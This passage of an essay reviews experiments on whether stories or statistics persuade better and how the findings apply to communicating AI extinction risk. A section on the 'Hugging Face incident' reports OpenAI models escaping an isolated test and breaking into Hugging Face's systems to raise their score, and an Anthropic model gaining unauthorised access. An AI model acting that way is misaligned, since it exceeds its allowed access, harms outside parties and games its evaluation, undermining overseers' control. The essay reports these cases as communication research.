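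Their own figures also cast doubt on the conclusion that the lead lasts for six months. When they tested whether it depended on the length of the delay, they found a coefficient of −.002 (p = .037) and described it as close to zero. But they recorded delays in days, so the lead shrinks by about 0.12 over two months. If it was 0.16 at the average delay, then:

lead ≈ 0.16 − 0.002 × (days − 62)

This gives a lead of 0.28 after one day, zero after about 140 days and slightly less than zero after 180. Because the published coefficient is rounded, the lead could reach zero anywhere between about four and six months. The studies with short delays may also have differed from the others in other ways. For example, the four laboratory studies found a later lead of 0.36, compared with 0.11 in the ten field studies. Still, a campaigner who needs an effect to last half a year shouldn't count on the average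 of 0.16.

Transportation explained little of the narratives' lead. People who got a narrative were more transported, or absorbed (0.21), and more absorbed people were slightly more persuaded (0.05). Multiplying the two shows that transportation accounted for about 0.01 of the total effect of about 0.14. In the later measurements, the link between absorption and persuasion was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant, so Oschatz and Marker conclude that transportation did not account for the lasting effect. But 0.05 and 0.03 are too close to show that its role changed, and both figures come from at most seven studies.

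Rahmani and colleagues have much more data on film, television and radio, with 377 findings from 77 experiments on 24,380 people. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, narratives moved attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.32, intentions by 0.30 and behaviour by 0.21. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.27 when measured immediately and 0.20 when measured between a week and two years later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

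Comparing these two averages is weak evidence that the effects persist, because they come from different sets of studies. For example, none of the online experiments measured effects after a delay. Studies that measured the same effect at both times are better evidence, and almost all of them found a decline. Some effects lasted more than a year. The effect of a film or radio drama therefore most likely fades gradually but not completely.

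### A story and a statistic the next day

Neither meta-analysis shows how long a story's effect lasts compared with a statistic's. Baesler and Burgoon tested this in *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*. People read one of the four messages described earlier and reported their beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. Both the vivid and the pallid statistic still had an effect after 48 hours, and the vivid one still did after a week. Neither story had a reliable effect at either delay.

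The stories' effect may not have faded faster than the statistics' effect. The statistics were more persuasive overall, so their effect could shrink more and still be large enough for the experiment to detect. If a statistic's effect fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and a story's fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the experiment might no longer detect the story's effect, even though it had faded less. The topic may have mattered too, since Baesler found in the later experiment with 100 students that the persuasiveness of stories and statistics varied by topic.

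*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) reported the opposite result from a larger experiment. Its 985 participants learned that three imaginary products had each received a number of reviews, and that any share of positive reviews was equally likely. For one product they then saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they saw a single review with a story of six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience, such as Justin's visit to a restaurant where the sushi fell apart and the waiter was rude. For the third they saw nothing more. They then estimated, for each product, the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive, and did so again a day later.

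The researchers paid for accuracy. A participant's chance of winning $30, in per cent, was:

100 − (estimate − truth)² / 100

Here the truth is 100 if the chosen review is positive and 0 if it is negative. Someone who thinks a positive review is 70% likely and answers 70 has a 91% chance of the prize if the review is positive and a 51% chance if it is negative. Her average chance is 79%, which falls to 70% if she exaggerates to 100. Honest estimates therefore give the best chance of winning, though only one participant in ten had an answer that counted for the prize.

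The table shows how many percentage points each kind of information moved estimates from the starting point of 50%. It also shows how many people remembered the next day what kind of information they had seen and whether it was favourable.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at once | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Effect after one day | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| Remembered the kind and direction | 27% | 61% |

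(The paper rounds the loss for stories up to 33%.)

On the first day, people gave the stories about the right weight. By Bayes' rule, the single review justified a shift of 18.7 points even without the details, and the average shift was 18.3. The mistake appeared the next day, when one customer's story, which at first had slightly less effect than a whole sample of reviews, had more than twice as much. Neither effect grew, so this is not an absolute sleeper effect.

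### Cues and interference

Graeber and colleagues explain the difference by how people retrieve memories. The name of a product is a cue that should bring back what the person learned about it. Other memories interfere if they resemble the right one. In a simplified form of their model, the chance of recalling the right memory is:

1 / (1 + s₁ + s₂ + …)

Each s is the similarity of a competing memory to the right one, from 0 to 1. The statistic "4 of 13 were positive" resembles any other fact about reviews, whereas a story about a rude waiter and stale fish is specific to one restaurant. Suppose each competing memory has a similarity of 0.6 to the statistic and 0.1 to the story. With two other products to remember, the chance of recall is 1/2.2, or 45%, for the statistic and 1/1.2, or 83%, for the story. With five others, the chances are 25% and 67%. With none, both are 100%.

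Several other experiments support this account. One, with 1,018 people, varied the number of products between one, three and six. The story's advantage over time was close to zero with one product and grew with the number of products, mainly because people forgot the statistic more. Stories are also easy to forget when they resemble one another. In another experiment, people read a favourable story about a bar and unfavourable ones about a restaurant and a café. When all three stories were about interior design, the one about the bar moved estimates by only 1.25 points the next day.

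Adding context to a bare number also helped its effect last. The researchers asked some people who saw a statistic, or a single rating without a story, to imagine what a typical review would say. This made no difference to their estimates that day, but it raised the next-day effect from 5.4 to 7.3 points and correct recall from 33% to 43%. This closed only part of the gap between statistics and stories.

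Emotional detail seems less important. People still remembered 49% of the stories with neutral details, compared with 61% of those whose details all matched the rating and 27% of the statistics. Among people who correctly remembered what they had seen, the effects of stories and statistics faded by almost the same amount, so statistics faded more overall because most people couldn't recall them.

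A story can also keep influencing people after it has been corrected, apparently for a different reason. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on each of four imaginary companies, two with a story and two without. Everyone then learned that one verdict of each kind was really about another company. Those two verdicts should no longer have affected estimates, but the one without a story still moved them by about 1 point and the one with a story by 4.2. They measured this immediately, so forgetting can't explain it. In this study, neutral stories had no more effect than the verdict alone, which suggests that the remaining influence comes from the good or bad impression a story creates.

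A sleeper effect can occur only if people distrust a message at first and later remember it without the distrust. Stories seem more likely than statistics to produce this effect, because people remember stories longer and discount them less completely. But the findings on memory and discounting come from different experiments, and nobody in the discounting experiment answered again after a delay.

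### Two results about beliefs

Graeber and colleagues found that the effect on beliefs fades more slowly after stories than after statistics. Oschatz and Marker found no difference in beliefs, even after an average of two months, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The most important difference is how much people had to remember. Participants in the studies that Oschatz and Marker pooled, like those in Baesler and Burgoon's, received one message on one subject. That most resembles the single-product condition, where the story had almost no advantage. The comparison messages also differed. An expert's explanation of why screening saves lives gives people far more context to remember than a statistic such as "4 of 13".

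The meta-analysis is also too imprecise to rule out that the effects of stories fade more slowly. The lead of narratives on beliefs rose over time from 0.02 to 0.11, as slower fading would predict, but Oschatz and Marker don't report testing whether the increase could be due to chance. In the product experiment, the story's lead after one day was about 0.4 standard deviations, judging from the published standard errors. The meta-analysis's confidence interval for later beliefs extends to 0.34, which excludes an average lead that large but not one half the size. Rahmani and colleagues don't settle the question either, because their estimate for narratives against equivalent information is 0.01 on beliefs, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.34.

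The time scales also differ, and a difference that appears overnight could disappear within two months if people eventually forget the stories too. People had no earlier opinion of the imaginary products, so their estimates moved back towards 50% as they forgot the evidence. But someone who reads about cancer screening already has beliefs about it, and will hear more from doctors and friends before the researchers follow up.

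Researchers could test which of these differences matters by giving people real messages about either one subject or six, each supported by a story, a bare statistic or a statistic with an explanation. They would then question separate groups after a day and after two months. If interference is the main cause, the story should remain more persuasive than the bare statistic only among people who read about six subjects, and the explained statistic should lose less of its effect than the bare one.

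Ordinary readers are probably closer to the six-product condition, because they see dozens of figures a week. That favours a story over a bare number, provided the story differs from others they have read. If a town sends out five leaflets on different emergencies and each describes a family in the dark, residents may remember the family but forget which leaflet told them to store water.

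## What counts as a story or a statistic when the catastrophe has not happened

The town warning its residents about power failures could describe a real family and take statistics from the records of 4,000 homes. A writer warning that AI could kill everyone can do neither, but still has at least five kinds of material to use. Most of them don't fit well under the experimenters' labels of "story" and "statistic".

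Some stories about AI risk are invented futures. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, follows AI systems as they take over AI research. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. Other stories are reported incidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Campaigners often mention Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide. News reports linked his death to his conversations with a chatbot.

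Writers also cite surveys of expert probabilities, such as the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the estimates of an audience at a Harvard book talk with that survey. Others point to a measured trend in capabilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Finally, a writer can offer a chain of reasoning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competition could push developers to deploy unsafe systems even though nobody gains from it, and describes how small, concrete failures might escalate.

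| Kind of message | What it reports directly | What a reader must still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Invented future | What its writers think could happen | Events like these are likely enough to matter |
| Reported incident | A harm from an existing system | More capable systems could do far greater harm |
| Expert survey | What researchers believe | Researchers can judge this question |
| Measured trend | What AI can do on certain tasks | The trend will continue, and the abilities are dangerous |
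| Chain of reasoning | Reasons for expecting a catastrophe | Each step holds |

### Percentages without a population

The figure in "5% of patients had a reaction" comes from counting patients, and a larger study could correct it. "A 5% chance of extinction" can't come from a count like this, because we have no set of past civilisations to count. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at "more than ten per cent within the next decade". He was stating how strongly he believed this would happen.

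A survey turns such beliefs into a real statistic, but the statistic describes researchers. The average is 5% if 100 researchers all say 5%, and also if 95 say zero and five say 100%, though expert opinion would be very different in the two cases. Either way, the reader has to decide how far to trust the experts, whereas a reader of the California drug study mainly has to trust the counting. Experiments in which the statistic was a dropout rate or a cure rate are therefore weak evidence of how people will respond to an expert's probability.

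METR's trend is an ordinary statistic, but it measures ability, not harm. The incident database comes closest to the material in the experiments because it holds real, countable cases. But a thousand incidents is a count without a denominator, and none of them is a case of human extinction. Adam Raine's death is anecdotal evidence that chatbots can endanger vulnerable teenagers. Getting from his death to a superintelligent system that kills everyone requires a separate argument.

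### An invented future is not a case

*AI 2027* has characters, dates and a plot, so a psychologist would probably classify it as a narrative. It differs as evidence from Joan's story or a carjacking report because its writers could have produced the same text whether the true risk was 1% or 50%. Its existence alone therefore shouldn't change a reader's estimate of the risk. It doesn't even prove that the event is possible, as one confirmed case would.

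AI 2027 isn't quite a forecast either. AI Futures Project says its goal is "predictive accuracy" but also calls the scenario "one of many possible futures". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about one chance in five that things move at least that quickly. During the project, the lead author's median date for the take-off moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members of the team had later dates. The team kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely.

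Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but further lowers the odds that it will happen as written. If a scenario contains ten developments, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

A scenario can show how the steps of an argument might fit together and let readers look for any step that fails. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories". The early part of *AI 2027* also covers months that have now passed, so readers can check it against events, which they can't do with a novel. A good record so far would be some reason to take the rest more seriously.

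An argument may contain neither a case nor a number, so comparisons of stories with statistics are the wrong evidence for a writer choosing between a scenario and an argument. O'Keefe and Hoeken's comparison of narrative with non-narrative messages is more relevant, because a non-narrative message can be an argument, but it covers only health.

### What has to be true for the health findings to carry over

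Someone who reads that a personal account made men more willing to get a hepatitis vaccine, and concludes that a story will win support for regulating AI, is relying on three premises:

1. The mechanisms that make stories persuasive about health also operate for AI risk.
2. Invented cases work like real ones.
3. Supporting a policy is enough like intending to get vaccinated.

There is some support for the first. Xu found no significant difference between stories and statistics on health topics or on other topics, so health may not be special. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Each was meant to make climate change feel relevant, get people thinking about the future, or convince them that their actions matter. Those that stressed social relevance did the most to get people to share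 news articles. Relevance can evidently help motivate people about a slow, global threat as well as a disease, though this study did not compare stories with statistics.

De Wit and colleagues thought the hepatitis account worked because a careful reader couldn't easily assume he was different from the careful man in it. This looks hard to reproduce for AI takeover, because no one has died in one and there is no real victim to write about. A writer can invent a victim, but the story then shows readers they are at risk only if they already accept that a takeover could happen.

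The evidence on the second premise is more limited than it appears. The experimenters invented many of their cases, including Joan's and Jamie's, so invented cases clearly can persuade, but the messages presented them as real. Readers of a story set in the future know from the date that somebody made it up. Braddock and Dillard found mixed results on whether fiction and fact differ in their effect. Appel and Richter showed that fiction can change beliefs, but they tested claims about how the world already is, placed in a plot about something else, whereas the plot of an AI scenario is itself the doubtful claim.

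*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* used invented stories that the researchers drafted with ChatGPT and then edited. Experiments of this kind test invented AI stories directly, so they are a better guide to the effects of such stories than inferences from vaccine research.

The third premise is the weakest. A person can get a vaccine on her own, and it protects her. Her support for an AI law changes almost nothing unless many others share it, so she may see no point in acting. But telling a pollster that she supports the law takes almost no effort, so a message could raise support more easily than it raises vaccination. The BR-UK experiment is a specific reason for caution, because a favourable anecdote did not increase support for unpopular policies, and no one would predict that from the hepatitis study.

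### Leading with present harms

The harm a campaign focuses on also determines what kinds of evidence it can use. A campaign about chatbots and children can cite real victims and real counts, which a campaign about extinction doesn't have. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns should therefore begin with the harms people already see.

Their starting point is that politicians respond to issues the public ranks as important, and that the public ranks AI low. Years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement, and they give three psychological reasons:

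- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic.
- People engage poorly with anything they can't relate to their own lives, and an AI takeover has no precedent.

To illustrate the second reason, suppose the longest task an AI system can do takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After a year it is 8 hours. Someone who expects the second year to add the same 7 hours will predict 15 hours, but continued doubling gives 64.

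Trippenbach and colleagues would start with jobs, children and relationships. Anger about a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They don't claim this will happen by itself, and they acknowledge that a campaign could stall at age restrictions on chatbots.

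They surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 one-line messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these 18 messages is fairly precise. The ranking of themes is much less precise because each theme had only three messages. One mental-health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that removing it raised the theme's average to zero. Three different messages about extinction might also have done better. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people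 aged 18 to 24.

A deeper problem with the method is that respondents were judging which message would move them. In experiments by Collins and her colleagues, people making such judgements favoured vivid messages, though these changed attitudes no more than dull ones. The survey's own focus groups also cast doubt on such judgements, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

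The results don't fit the explanation about death very well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction beat those about existential risk, and the example the paper recommends, the suicide of a child, is an extremely painful reminder of death. The lack of a personal reference point is a better explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to account for an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed an invented nuclear war and which they count among the films that mobilised the public. They point out that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but it means that an invented catastrophe can move people if they have seen something like it. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these three mechanisms on AI risk.

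A later trial is better evidence, because it randomly assigned people to read about different harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post that supports the same view, reports that the research group Social Change Lab measured willingness to act among 3,467 British adults. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Extinction came last under two quite different methods, but the results for jobs differed, which suggests that a campaigner can't simply take the best theme from either. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the highest-scoring harm, in which case it doesn't show how many more people would act.

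The post also contrasts the largest protest yet against extinction risk from AI, a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which 1,800 people signed. Part of the gap is because signing a petition takes much less time than marching.

### Saying it directly

The main reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They treat a belief in the danger as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to see the threat as obvious and serious if the speaker does. Soares suspects that many people who work on AI policy mistake their own discomfort for evidence that listeners would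 react badly.

Neither message test bears on Soares's claim, because both gave people text to read and he is describing how a person speaks. His claim rests on experience, since nobody has yet run a controlled test in which trained speakers make the same case with and without embarrassment. That experience carries some weight. Even *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites ControlAI, a campaign group whose team of three used catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back safety measures. But those were private conversations with legislators, where a speaker can answer objections, while the post's advice concerns crowds of voters.

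Polls have also weakened the premise that people can't take extinction seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about it has since reached 61%, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% then, 44% now). In September 2026, after Hubinger and other insiders had spoken out, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. No experiment connects the warnings to these figures, but people who avoided thinking about extinction would be unlikely to answer this way.

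Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities want AI to be developed more carefully but that it "isn't yet extremely important to them". For Trippenbach and colleagues, this shows that talk of extinction doesn't mobilise people. Someone who agrees with Soares can answer that insiders have only recently begun to give plain warnings, and that most earlier warnings were hedged.

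Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about present harms, so worry about one risk does not seem to displace worry about another. A campaign could therefore talk about both. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends a similar approach, which is to raise the catastrophic risk but start from values the listener already holds, and to speak plainly and personally.

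How soon a campaign has to bring up extinction depends largely on what it is asking for. Safety tests and audits make sense to a parent who has only heard about chatbots, but a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would be an odd response to a harmful companion app. A voter who knows only about the app has no reason to defend the ban when AI companies describe its downsides.

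## Experiments with stories and incidents about AI risk

A few researchers have tested messages about AI directly. Tabi Ward's honours thesis is the test most like the older comparisons of stories with statistics. She and her colleagues describe it in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*.

### One victim or many

Ward and her colleagues wrote short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

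Concern rose whichever story people read. It's hard to say how much of that rise the stories caused, because there was no control group that read about something else. People who rate their concern, read about a deepfake and then answer the same question again can guess which answer the researchers expect. Comparing the two versions is more informative, since both groups could make the same guess.

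People who read the statistical version ended up 0.06 points less concerned than people who read about an individual (p = .016). The post doesn't give the rating scale, but 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the range on a five-point scale and 1% on a seven-point scale. The p-value also allows a rough estimate of the effect size. A p of .016 means that the difference is about 2.41 times its standard error, so with two equal groups:

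d ≈ 2 × 2.41 / √1,794 ≈ 0.11

Even a d of 0.11 is probably too high. If the researchers adjusted for people's earlier concern, they removed much of the ordinary variation in answers, which makes the same difference look larger. At a d of 0.11, a random reader of the individual version would be more concerned than a random reader of the statistical version about 53% of the time. The effect is about as small as the average identifiable victim effect in charity appeals before correction for publication bias.

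### Was it the vividness?

According to the text of the post, readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and this explained why those stories raised concern more. But a caption in the same post has the individual stories as *less* vivid. The published statistics show which is right. The researchers coded individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and estimated an indirect effect through vividness of −0.04. An indirect effect is the product of two steps:

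(change in vividness from individual to statistical) × (change in concern per point of vividness) = −0.04

The product is negative, so one step must be positive and the other negative. If vivid stories raise concern, the statistical versions must have been less vivid, which matches the text. The caption could be right only if vivid stories lowered concern, which would contradict the post's main advice, so it is almost certainly a mistake. The caption also codes the groups as 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, so someone may have mixed them up when labelling the chart.

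The researchers' conclusion that vividness fully accounted for the difference is too strong. They base it on the remaining part (−0.02) not being statistically significant, but with a standard error of 0.03, its confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.04, so it could be as large as the whole difference. They also tested how much control people felt they had over the risk, which explained essentially none of the difference.

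A reader may call a story vivid because it worried her, so vividness has the same weakness as an explanation that perceived risk had in the hepatitis experiment. Stories about individuals may also produce more sympathy, which could raise both ratings. Testing a pallid story about an individual and a vivid set of statistics, like those Baesler and Burgoon wrote, would help to separate these explanations.

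The most compelling story described a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was about a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. Readers evidently didn't dismiss it for being invented, which is encouraging for anyone writing about events that haven't happened. But a nerve agent is much more frightening than a facial recognition error, so a real nerve agent attack might have worked even better. The story also isn't about AI taking over, and seems closer to the fear of people using AI to harm others. In the 2026 survey by Quinnipiac University, Americans were much more worried about that than about future AI threatening humans.

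The post also suggests that few readers will see the danger in asking an AI to make an exact copy of a strawberry, cell by cell, and that they may find it easier to imagine AI systems that earn money, rent more hardware and grow to a "population" of billions. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because both examples are arguments and no participant read a version that made its case by reasoning alone.

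One commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* objected that the strawberry example was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to raise concern, and that raising concern is a good goal only if people also come to understand something true. The reply accepted both points. This experiment would have counted a story as a success if it frightened readers about facial recognition, even if they learned nothing else.

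### Putting the reader in the story

A writer who has no real victims to describe can make the reader the main character. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding, and the other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither was about AI risk, but both are useful here because they concern policy on a harm that most participants had never experienced.

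Participants first answered questions about their lives, such as their daily routines. A language model used each person's answers to write the opening of a story about them. In one example, the participant needs a specialist, but the first appointment is 14 months away because of cuts to training grants. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. They accepted about 17% of the suggestions.

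One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic. The other used the same system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. Everyone then rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and answered questions about policy. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. The last column is the second minus the first, calculated using unrounded figures.

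| Topic and outcome | Co-written story against expert story | Co-written story against unrelated writing | Expert story against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Science funding, attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Satellites, closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Satellites, attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The co-written stories made both issues feel closer, but they clearly changed attitudes only on satellites. People who had written about a satellite attack rated their willingness to vote against a candidate who cut satellite security at 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 62 for those who had read the expert's story and 58 for those who had written about something unrelated. On science funding, the co-written stories' advantage over unrelated writing could easily be due to chance. About a third of their advantage over the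 expert's story comes from that story doing slightly worse than no message on the topic.

The last column matters most to someone writing an article or a leaflet, because every reader gets the same text. The experts' stories made the issues feel about half a standard deviation closer, but neither reliably changed attitudes. The confidence intervals are roughly −0.21 to 0.09 for science funding and −0.04 to 0.28 for satellites, so a small benefit is possible, especially for satellites. A story can apparently make a remote problem feel closer without changing people's views on policy much.

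The science story was a poor match for the topic, though. It was about a girl whose cancer disappeared after a new immunotherapy and was meant to encourage support for science, whereas the co-written stories were about what happens when funding is cut. The satellite story was a fairer comparison, since it came from a NATO workshop and described how an attack would affect everyday life.

### From closeness to policy

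Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes to science funding changed less than attitudes to satellite security because they were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and people's political ideology predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, co-writing improved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story among people who knew little about the subject, but made no difference among the rest.

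If that is right, the large satellite effect is probably a poor guide to AI, because most Americans are already worried about AI, as the Quinnipiac University poll showed. But people can have firm views about AI and none about whether companies should have to report dangerous incidents, so a story about a specific policy might change opinions more.

The science questions may also have been less sensitive to changes in opinion. There were only two, and one asked how much American science had benefited participants personally over the past decade. A story about a future cut gives them little reason to change that answer. The average was 3.84 out of 5 after co-writing and 3.83 after unrelated writing.

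It is tempting to assume that closeness is what changes attitudes, but the science experiment gives a reason for doubt. People who felt one standard deviation closer to the issue were 0.41 more supportive. Compared with unrelated writing, co-writing raised closeness by 0.80, so if closeness caused that difference in support, attitudes should have improved by:

0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 0.33

Attitudes improved by only 0.10. Something else about the co-written story might have pushed them down by the remaining 0.23, but a simpler explanation is that people who already supported science funding were more likely to call it relevant to their lives. The figure of 0.41 would then overstate the effect of closeness, just as Ward's figures could overstate the effect of vividness.

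Participants' comments suggest that the stories may also have distracted some people from the policy question. About 13% of the substantive complaints in the science experiment came from people who had focused on their personal predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy. A person imagining a long wait for a doctor, for example, may think about finding another doctor rather than about policy. An AI story about one family's survival could have the same weakness if it never shows what a government could have done earlier.

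Concrete detail helped some people and put others off. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story's success and for its failure. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes moved more in that experiment, so scepticism from a few readers doesn't mean a scenario has failed on average.

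None of this depends on the risk being real. The researchers demonstrate the system with a scenario in which gravity stops working, and they warn that someone could use the system to make an invented danger feel personal. They measured everything immediately, and they tested the personal details, the opening and the act of writing only in combination. A leaflet that addresses the reader as "you" includes little of this, so it shouldn't be expected to work as well.

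### The Hugging Face incident

Until July 2026, writers had few real cases of AI escaping human control to choose from. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a newer case, in which OpenAI was testing, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models broke out and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test, and broke into its systems to get a better score.

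Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. The immediate damage was limited. Booth writes that observers call the attack the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

A week later, the research firm Engagious began testing messages about AI risk on American focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reaction to each part of a message.

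The first-round script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

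This is the most directly relevant result so far for a campaigner, but also the least rigorous. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, and focus groups are usually small. It also didn't randomly assign people to hear the warnings or the incident. If the August groups happened to include a few more people who already distrusted AI companies, they would have responded better to almost any script.

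The script also changed in other ways. The first version claimed that AI is making people dumber, which did poorly because users didn't think it applied to them. The second version instead claimed that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Listeners who have just heard their own objection stated fairly may be more willing to hear the answer, whether or not it describes a real incident.

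Even if the incident made the difference, it's unclear whether it would have persuaded people better than a statistic, an argument or a different authority. The passage it replaced was an appeal to the authority of people selling the technology. Conservatives might ignore Altman's warning because they distrust him, or because they think he is advertising how powerful the product is. The same warning from a retired general might have persuaded them.

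A proper test would vary only this passage of the script. Each conservative participant could hear warnings from company leaders, warnings from people with no stake in the industry, an argument for why an AI system might escape, or the Hugging Face account. With about 400 people per version, or 1,600 in all, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two versions.

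Engagious also expected from the start that present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, should come before catastrophe in a message. It recommends that order, with the incident linking the two. But it doesn't report trying a script that opened with catastrophe, so its results don't settle the disagreement between MIRI and Trippenbach and colleagues about where to start.

### What the incident is evidence for

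The incident disproves the belief that AI systems would never break out of a test and attack a real company. But like any single case, it is much weaker evidence about how often such incidents happen, and it doesn't show that an AI system could kill large numbers of people.

Other cases make the incident look less like a fluke. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company, and Anthropic disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The attack was also larger than the focus groups could have known. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an outside investigation, published after the second round, which found that about 700 AI agents had taken part.

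People still disagree about what the incident means. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* rejects the idea that a rogue AI escaped and blames a chain of poor human decisions. That explanation has some merit. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software, and OpenAI missed several chances to notice what the agents were doing. But the two accounts are compatible, because careless people left a way out, and the models found it and used it to attack a company nobody had told them to attack.

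How a writer tells the story still affects what it seems to support. Listeners who blame carelessness may want security rules and inspections but see no reason to fear more capable systems in careful hands. Engagious tested an opposing script, but the claims it describes from that script are about benefits such as better health and a stronger economy. It doesn't report how well the incident persuaded people who had also heard it blamed on human error, which is the reply a campaigner should expect.

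Some campaigns may not need to make catastrophe plausible. In the first round, before anyone heard about the Hugging Face incident, participants supported all six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. These included government testing, mandatory incident reports and a way to shut AI systems down in a crisis. Conservatives in both rounds preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general. The incident may matter more for a proposal such as a ban on superintelligence, but Engagious did not test a proposal of that kind.

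## Experiments with arguments and articles about AI risk

Researchers have also given people arguments, talks or articles about AI risk and asked for their views afterwards, usually without a story for comparison.

### Ten short arguments

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects arguments that AI could wipe out or disempower humanity. Each argument consists of two to four abstract statements, without characters or incidents. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI "species" that did both better than humans would dominate humanity.

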